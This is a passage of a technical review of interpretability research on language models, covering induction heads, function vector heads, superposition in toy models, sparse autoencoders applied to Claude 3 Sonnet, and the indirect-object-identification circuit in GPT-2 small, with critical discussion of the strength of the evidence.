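Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, including small models with one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and six larger models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Reading the mechanism from the weights wasn't feasible in models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that following token's score.

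"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss at the 50th token of an input and the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, when the loss curve also had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

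The models' predictions on the text of a Harry Potter novel show what they had learned. They became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" after its first appearance, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two events that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They changed the architecture to let each key include information from the preceding token, which allows a single layer to form induction heads. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier. Removing induction heads from trained small models greatly reduced in-context learning, and in small attention-only models these heads accounted for almost all of it. Olsson and colleagues did not run this removal test on the larger models.

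For larger models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offered examples and an argument from continuity with small ones. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head attended to the corresponding words in translations between English, French and German. In an invented classification task, where for instance a month followed by an animal had the label 0, another head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. These examples suggested a looser version of the rule, in which a head finds something similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what followed it. The measurements also looked alike in small and large models, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism was the same.

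Olsson and colleagues rated their strongest evidence for each claim:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also described a plausible alternative. The abrupt change might happen when heads in different layers start to work together in general. Larger models can form many such combinations, and induction heads might be only a small part of them.

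The argument from continuity has another weakness. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, but this measure leaves out the first ten tokens, where large models gain most of their advantage over small ones. The similar results are therefore poor evidence that small and large models use context in the same way.

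### Few-shot learning depends more on other heads

"In-context learning" often refers more specifically to learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt. Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning but chose the difference in loss because it was more general.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To identify function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

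Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score hardly overlapped, but function vector heads tended to have fairly high induction scores, and induction heads tended to have fairly high function vector scores. Earlier ablations of induction heads had therefore removed some function vector heads as well. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

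In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Someone who studied only that model would overestimate how much induction heads matter in a model a hundred times larger.

The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks and then tested them on other few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens. This could explain part of the gap, but not why induction heads did no better than random ones. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew. The original claim is therefore better supported for that measure than for few-shot learning.

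The looser matching rule also has some support. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found "concept induction heads", which copy whole words. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", an ordinary induction head attends to its first token, "window", while a concept induction head attends to its last, "ane", where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

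Removing ordinary induction heads from Llama 2 stopped it from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Removing concept induction heads damaged translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, but not literal copying. The results were less clear for Pythia, one of the four models tested. Models began to paraphrase text they were supposed to repeat when 32 ordinary induction heads were removed. Llama 3, for example, rewrote a short Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact form of the same instructions.

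Olsson and colleagues had found individual heads that did both literal copying and translation. Feucht and colleagues also found some heads that did both, but heads' scores for the two kinds of copying were uncorrelated. The large models thus contain a mechanism related to the one in the two-layer model, mostly in separate heads that the original test could miss.

### Training a model not to copy

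Induction heads might be a necessary stage in a model's training even if they matter little for few-shot tasks once it is finished. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt tracked, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, and no heads changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help models learn the more complex function vector heads.

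Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by training a one-billion-parameter model with little incentive to copy. They left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already appeared together in the same input. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. They then compared this model with an ordinary one on 34 tasks whose answers normally require more than copying.

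| | Ordinary training | Repeated pairs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with an induction score above 80%, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example in the prompt has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Excluding the same number of tokens at random left copying almost unchanged, at 93.5%, so having less training data did not alone cause the loss of copying. The model trained without repeated pairs showed no abrupt change, but it learned the tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model and still developed function vector heads. The ordinary model's accuracy fell when Şahin and colleagues removed examples that happened to contain the answer, because some of that accuracy had come from copying.

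This is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require many induction heads to form abruptly. Some copying remained, so it doesn't show that models can do without induction heads entirely. Accuracy was low, at about 6% for translation even in the model that did better. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, though two further runs and a comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

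In the ordinary model, the difference in loss between early and late tokens jumped, as Olsson and colleagues had reported, but the jump disappeared when Şahin and colleagues looked only at tokens that copying could not predict. The abrupt change thus seems to consist mainly of learning to copy. Copying could help with many tokens, but fewer depend on it than the 31.7% figure suggests, because that figure includes common pairs such as "of the" that a model could predict without an earlier occurrence to copy.

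Şahin and colleagues describe work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who gave some tokens more weight than others while training a model with 3 million parameters. This let them speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

### The same behaviour with different steps

The two-layer model gave researchers a specific component to look for and a simple way to recognise it. They can give any language model a repeated random sequence and see which heads attend to the earlier copy of the token that comes next. Olsson and colleagues found such heads in every model they examined that had more than one layer.

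However, heads that pass this test can work in different ways. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 also produces induction heads in another way. In the Dursley example, an earlier head at position 9 would attend to the previous "urs", at position 3, and copy its position instead of its identity. The induction head would then attend to the next position, 4. This requires the residual stream to contain position information, which it did not in the models they trained. Someone who assumed that GPT-2 worked like the two-layer model would predict its behaviour correctly but could be wrong about which earlier head that behaviour depended on.

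Some heads in larger models also match the pattern without copying. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attended to the expected token and lowered its score. They left open what purpose these heads serve.

Finding induction heads in a large model also explains only a small part of the model. Elhage and colleagues note that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads interact with these layers, so analysing attention alone would explain less than the remaining third.

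## A toy model of superposition, and its use on Claude 3 Sonnet

To analyse an MLP layer, researchers must work out what its activations mean. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with an MLP because it is, in some sense, the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". Its neurons can't be read one at a time, like the variables in a program, because most of them are polysemantic, meaning that each mixes several features. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard used a toy model to show how such neurons can arise. Their work led to a method for separating the features, which Anthropic applied to a commercial language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024.

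### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In Bricken and colleagues' model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron fire can't tell which of the four is present without looking at other neurons, which may be just as ambiguous. The neuron's outgoing weights are equally hard to interpret, since each affects how the model handles all four. Researchers would have to interpret combinations of neurons, which brings back the curse of dimensionality.

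According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network has more useful features to represent than it has neurons. A network with only 100 neurons can still represent 1,000 features by giving each one its own direction, if the directions partly overlap. Each neuron then helps represent many features.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron that is either on or off, in a model whose inputs each contain one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. Each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic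 neuron, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train language models without superposition and gave up partly because the neurons remained polysemantic.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network in which the features are known in advance. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each of which is the strength of one feature. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

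h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of constants called biases. The loss is the average over inputs of

Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In the smallest case, the network has one dimension for two features. It can represent one feature and ignore the other, or it can use W = [1, −1], which points the two features in opposite directions. Then the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the network returns 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, then h is 0.5 and the network returns 0.5 and 0, so both values are off by 0.3.

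The ReLU makes sharing worthwhile. Without it, the network would return 0.8 and −0.8 when only the first feature was active, and the error on the second feature would cancel any benefit from sharing. Elhage and colleagues found that the same network without a ReLU never represents more features than it has dimensions.

Whether sharing the dimension lowers the loss depends on how often both features are active together. Suppose both have an importance of 1, and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. If they share the dimension and the biases are zero, errors occur only when both are active, and the average loss is p²/3. If one feature has the dimension to itself, the network's best output for the other is that feature's average value, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4.

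| How often each feature is active | Loss if one feature has the dimension to itself | Loss if they share it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The two losses are equal when p is 4/7, or about 57%. At that point the best arrangement changes, and the weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the change happens when p is 16%. Elhage and colleagues calculated the losses of these arrangements and trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance. The trained networks showed the same kind of sharp boundary, which the researchers compare to a phase change in physics.

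### Five features in two dimensions

When the network has two dimensions for five features of different importance, how many it represents again depends on sparsity. When the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represents all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

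In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. When one feature is active at full strength, the two features on the far side each receive −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. Its two neighbours each receive 0.31, which is an error. The trained networks reduce this error with slightly negative biases and lengthen the five vectors to compensate for the biases.

Elhage and colleagues then varied how often one of the five features was active, while the others were each active 5% of the time. The pentagon changed shape gradually at first. When that feature became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two pairs of opposites, and the network stopped representing it.

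In larger versions, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions also tended to form particular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Features that often occur together tended to be perpendicular, while features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions. Something similar may happen in real models. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and they note that languages are natural candidates for sharing a neuron because a text is rarely in two at once.

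Elhage and colleagues considered the geometry almost "too elegant to be true". They thought it was probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model, and that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since confirmed part of the picture mathematically, proving upper and lower bounds on the loss of such networks that are tight when the features are very sparse. These bounds concern the toy model and add no evidence about language models.

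### How many directions fit

A space with n dimensions can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues cite this as a known result.

Choose N vectors at random by making each of their n coordinates either 1/√n or −1/√n. Every vector then has length 1. The dot product of two of them, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is a sum of n random terms of size 1/n, and these mostly cancel. A standard inequality limits the probability that the dot product is larger than ε in either direction to 2e^(−nε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed the limit is less than

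N² e^(−nε²/2).

If N is e^(nε²/4), this is less than one, so at least one choice of N vectors must have no such pairs.

The residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so this guarantees about 2,200 directions with all dot products below 0.2, meaning that every pair is within 12° of perpendicular. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions guaranteed, to about 4.7 million. However, the exponential growth produces large numbers only when there are many dimensions, and a stricter limit requires more of them. If the limit is 0.1, the formula guarantees only six directions in 768 dimensions, fewer than the 768 perpendicular directions available.

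Even if a network has room for all the feature directions, superposition only works if most features are inactive on any given input, because active features interfere with each other. With random directions in 768 dimensions, each active feature typically shifts the reading of any other by about 0.036 times its own strength. A hundred equally strong active features together typically cause an error of about 0.36 times the strength of one feature, because errors of random sign grow with the square root of their number.

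### Undoing superposition with a sparse autoencoder

If a network's activations are sums of a few features from a long list, it may be possible to recover the list. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. Solving it exactly is impractical in general, since it is NP-hard even to find which few features are active when every feature's direction is known. Bricken and colleagues used an approximate method called a sparse autoencoder. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed the same approach at about the same time.

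A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its first layer takes an activation vector h and computes a strength for each entry in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ).

Its second layer uses these strengths to rebuild the activations from the dictionary's directions dᵢ:

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Training adjusts eᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b to minimise the average of

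‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, known as an L1 penalty, grows as more entries are used or as they are used more strongly, and the number λ sets the balance between the two terms. (Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each dᵢ at 1, whereas the version above, from Anthropic's later work, allows the length to vary.) Researchers call the dictionary's entries features too, but they are trying to find out whether the entries match anything the model uses.

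The example of two features in one dimension shows how the penalty helps. Suppose h is −0.3 and the dictionary contains the directions +1 and −1. Strengths of 0 and 0.3 reproduce h exactly, but so do 0.5 and 0.8. The penalty is 0.3λ for the first solution and 1.3λ for the second, so training favours the first. That is correct if only one feature was active, but wrong if both were, at 0.5 and 0.8. Like the toy network, the autoencoder relies on the features rarely being active together.

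Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful method might extract features that the model itself cannot use. A sparse autoencoder has about the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should be roughly as good as the model at separating features.

Toy models with known features were crucial to the researchers' early progress, because they could check whether an autoencoder had recovered the right features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents this history as a case study of how a well-posed hypothesis can lead to a practical tool, and describes the toy model as a "model organism" for superposition. The idea of sparse, overlapping directions was the main thing that carried over to larger models. The method doesn't depend on the pentagons and tetrahedra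 that features formed in the toy model.

### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of their transformer's MLP. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers focused on one with 4,096. In that dictionary, 168 features were never active across 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million.

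One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature, and no single neuron has a similar pattern of activity. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, and its dictionary contained a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original Arabic feature.

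To judge more typical features, one author scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant the explanation was quite good, and a score of 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A language model also used explanations of the features and neurons to predict which tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

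Replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 21% of the amount that removing the MLP did, so Bricken and colleagues say the dictionary's features recover 79% of the MLP's contribution. The dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that these percentages may be misleading because they expect a long tail of features, with more and more needed to explain each further part of the loss.

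A dictionary might also describe patterns in the text instead of anything the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. The autoencoder found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of its other features. This suggests that the richer features depend on the transformer's training. The ablations are better evidence, because the autoencoder is trained without any information about how a feature affects the model's output.

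### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model, and Anthropic's researchers did not know whether the method would work on a large one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized commercial model at the time. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

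The researchers first trained many smaller autoencoders to decide how to use their computation. The loss fell roughly as a power law with increasing computation, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They had no direct measure of a dictionary's quality. A low loss tended to go with interpretable features, but they had little confidence that it was the best guide to quality.

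Some of the features are much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to descriptions in several languages and to images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responds to errors in Python, C and Scheme code, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. A third responds to functions that add two numbers, including those that call another function to do the addition.

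Templeton and colleagues tested features by fixing their values while the model ran. When they set the code-error feature to three times its usual maximum, the model reported an error in correct code. When they set the addition feature to five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. These results show that the features affect the model's output in ways that fit their descriptions. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because such values never occur in ordinary use. The researchers also set features to zero on particular prompts, which avoids this problem.

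The researchers also found features related to deception, flattery and biological weapons, but cautioned against concluding much from their existence. A model trained on many stories about lying will presumably represent lying, whether or not it lies. They mainly tested whether a concept is present when its feature is active. They found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which matters more to anyone who wants to use a feature as a warning signal.

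### Missing features

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The model evidently has information that has no separate feature in the dictionary. The reconstruction may still contain this information, because several features can represent it in combination. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

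Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary had a 50% chance of including a concept that occurred slightly less than once in N tokens, where N is the number of features in use. This number was much smaller than the dictionary's size, because many features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

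| Size of dictionary | Dead features | Features in use | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

Finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion features in use, more than 80 times as many as the largest had. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training data to grow in proportion to the number of features, and the computation is proportional to the product of the two. On these assumptions, the larger dictionary would need about 7,000 times as much computation. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. With their methods, finding the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model took.

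Splitting activations into features partly avoids exponential growth, as intended, because tens of millions of features are far fewer than the possible combinations of activations. But nobody can read 12 million descriptions. The method also finds the rarest concepts last, and these may include some of those that matter most for safety.

### The unexplained part of the activations

If a dictionary explains 65% of the variance, up to 35% is left in an error term that nobody has interpreted. Some of this error comes from the penalty. For a feature of strength a that is active alone, the autoencoder's estimate f minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates every active feature, a problem known as shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believed this significantly harmed their results, and other groups have proposed changes that reduce it.

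The remaining error could be made up of rare features, and then larger dictionaries should gradually reduce it. It could also be something that can't be written as a sparse sum, which no dictionary of this kind would capture. Templeton and colleagues mention experiments in which Wes Gurnee removed the error and found effects interesting enough for others to investigate. This is a reason not to dismiss the error as harmless noise.

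The share of variance explained is also a poor guide to how many features a dictionary has found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) created artificial data from known features and trained four leading types of autoencoder on it. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet may do better or worse, since its activations may be easier or harder to separate than the artificial data. But explaining 65% of the variance doesn't rule out equally poor recovery.

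Korznikov and colleagues also tested real activations, using autoencoders whose feature directions or activation patterns they constrained to random values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting properties of the input from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

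This control differs from Bricken and colleagues' shuffled transformer. They showed that features make less sense when the model is untrained. That is compatible with what Korznikov and colleagues showed, which is that common scores barely change when much of the dictionary is untrained. The newer result mainly undermines average scores as evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. It weakens the case for individual features less when researchers have tested them in several ways, as they did with the one for Arabic script.

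### Dictionaries that change with their size

The single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary becomes eleven narrower ones in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Larger dictionaries also contain features, such as a group about earthquakes, that have no counterpart in smaller ones.

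This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the model's variables. A program has a definite number of variables, but researchers choose the number of entries in a dictionary, and nothing in the results indicates when to stop adding them. One reply is that the dictionaries are like maps at different scales. The eleven San Francisco features point in similar directions to the original one and have related meanings, so the smaller dictionary is less detailed but not wrong. This is reasonable for a topic like San Francisco, but an explanation of how the model computes something could change with the dictionary's size. Templeton and colleagues say that some of their results might look different if the autoencoder had grouped concepts about AI or dishonesty differently.

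Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Bricken and colleagues found closely matching features in two separately trained transformers, which they took as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. However, they had chosen features that were easy to analyse for detailed study. More recent work suggests that typical features are less reproducible. *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces* (Gerasimov and colleagues, 2026, cited in the 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*) finds that individual features are unstable but the subspaces they span are more consistent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a dictionary can work well even if its features are not reproducible. If this is right, a good reconstruction does not show that another training run would produce the same features.

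### Features with more than one dimension

Researchers who use a dictionary assume that each feature is a single direction and varies only in strength. The networks that learned modular addition suggest a problem with this assumption, because they represented numbers as points on circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for similar structures in language models.

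Any two directions span a plane, so calling a feature two-dimensional requires a stricter definition. A feature is called reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a place's representation. Different dog breeds would be parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates satisfy a² + b² = 1, so each restricts the other, and both are usually nonzero.

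Sparse autoencoders tend to hide such circles. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1. Rebuilding a point from two perpendicular directions it lies halfway between incurs a penalty of 1.41, but the penalty is only 1 if the point has its own direction. The penalty therefore encourages a separate entry for each day. Each entry is easy to interpret, but only the angles between entries show that Sunday comes between Saturday and Monday.

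Engels and colleagues used this to find the circles. They grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and tested whether the result was irreducible. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. They also found the circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters.

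Engels and colleagues also asked models to add days and months, such as which month comes four months after October. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. When they altered the circles in these two models, the effects on the answers suggested that the models use the circles for the calculation. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as random guessing would. Finding a structure in a model's activations therefore doesn't show what the model uses it for.

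The objection is less damaging than the paper's title suggests. Engels and colleagues reject the claim that all features are one-dimensional, but keep the claim that activations are sums of a few features. In their version, each feature may occupy a small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. They later changed the title to say that not all features are "one-dimensionally linear". Templeton and colleagues had also considered features with more dimensions quite plausible. Researchers can accept this revision and keep using dictionaries if they look at groups of entries as well as single ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines how well this works for more complicated manifolds, which are curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

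### Whether activations are sums of features at all

A more basic doubt is whether activations are sums of features at all. An autoencoder will produce a dictionary for any data, as it did for the shuffled transformer, so producing one is not evidence that the model's activations have this structure.

Elhage and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect sums. Most of a network's computation is multiplying and adding, and a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. A feature encoded in a more complicated way would take additional layers to read. They accept that such encodings are possible and give an example, but think they would usually be inefficient. Sums are therefore plausible as the main form of representation, though a network with more layers than it needs could have exceptions.

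The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because whether features are directions depends on what counts as a feature. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that it did not seem to represent black and white pieces as directions. Neel Nanda then showed that it did have directions for the current player's pieces and the opponent's. This supported the hypothesis, but it also means that any failure to find directions can be blamed on looking for the wrong features.

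Even if the hypothesis is true, a dictionary for one layer is only part of an explanation. Templeton and colleagues believe that models spread many features across several layers, and that attention heads have their own form of superposition. Researchers would also need to know how features affect each other, and overlapping directions create many small connections between features that may serve no purpose. (Anthropic's later graphs for single prompts are an attempt to trace these effects.)

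Templeton and colleagues described superposition as a useful theory that "still isn't that tested", and in 2026 researchers still disagree about how much dictionaries reveal. Papers have also reached opposite conclusions about whether sparse autoencoders outperform simpler methods in practical uses. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. A convenient description may be enough for steering a model or forming hypotheses about it, but showing that a model has no dangerous behaviour would require knowing what is in the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out.

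## One behaviour in GPT-2 small and one in Chinchilla

Researchers can also explain a single behaviour and leave most of the network undescribed, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to describe everything a layer represents. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI), because the model has to name the person who receives something. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the paper attributes most of this behaviour to 26 of those 144 heads. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind applied similar methods to Chinchilla, which has about 600 times as many parameters.

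### A restricted set of sentences

The sentences came from 15 templates, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave an OBJECT to". Each template had two versions that differed in which name came first. Wang and colleagues filled them with first names from a list of 100 and with 20 common words for places and objects. The templates can produce at most about 120 million sentences, compared with the 10^4814 inputs that GPT-2 can receive.

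The sentences are also almost identical. A researcher can change only which name appears twice and see which activations change. Every name, place and object is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up position by position.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the difference between the model's scores for the two names. Across 100,000 sentences, the recipient's score was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes the recipient about 35 times as probable as the giver. The recipient scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences, but its probability averaged only 49%, since many other words could follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on this task, presumably because of stricter scoring or different sentences.

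### Tracing the circuit back from the output

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which have 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, possible subsets. Testing a billion subsets per second would take about 7 × 10^26 years, and finding the smallest adequate subset is hard in general. Wang and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the output. They looked for the heads that directly affect it, then for the heads that affect those, and so on. Each stage takes 144 tests, one per head, so the whole search takes hundreds.

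Ordinary activation patching, in which a component gets its activation from another sentence, also captures everything that the component influences through later heads. To isolate a direct connection between a head (the sender) and a later component (the receiver), Wang and colleagues developed path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Store every head's output from both runs.
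2. Run the original sentence again with every head fixed at its stored output, except that the sender gets its output from the three-name sentence. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.

Fixing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route through them. If the score difference still falls, the direct connection between sender and receiver matters. The MLPs are not fixed, so a "direct" connection may pass through an MLP.

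The search produced seven groups of heads:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the preceding token was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", the token after the first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
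| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Together, the groups carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues guess that the negative name movers make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

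The researchers tested the proposed roles separately. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to the recipient. To check that these heads copy names in general, they multiplied the vectors for various names by each head's matrices and converted the result into token scores. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

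### Heads that pass on a position

The S-inhibition heads could send the name movers the identity of the name to avoid or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences where one or both were different. The table shows the resulting score difference, where a negative number means the model gives "John" the higher score.

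| Name signal | Position of "John" | Position of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple formula fits these six numbers with an average error of about 7% of the normal score difference:

score difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t.

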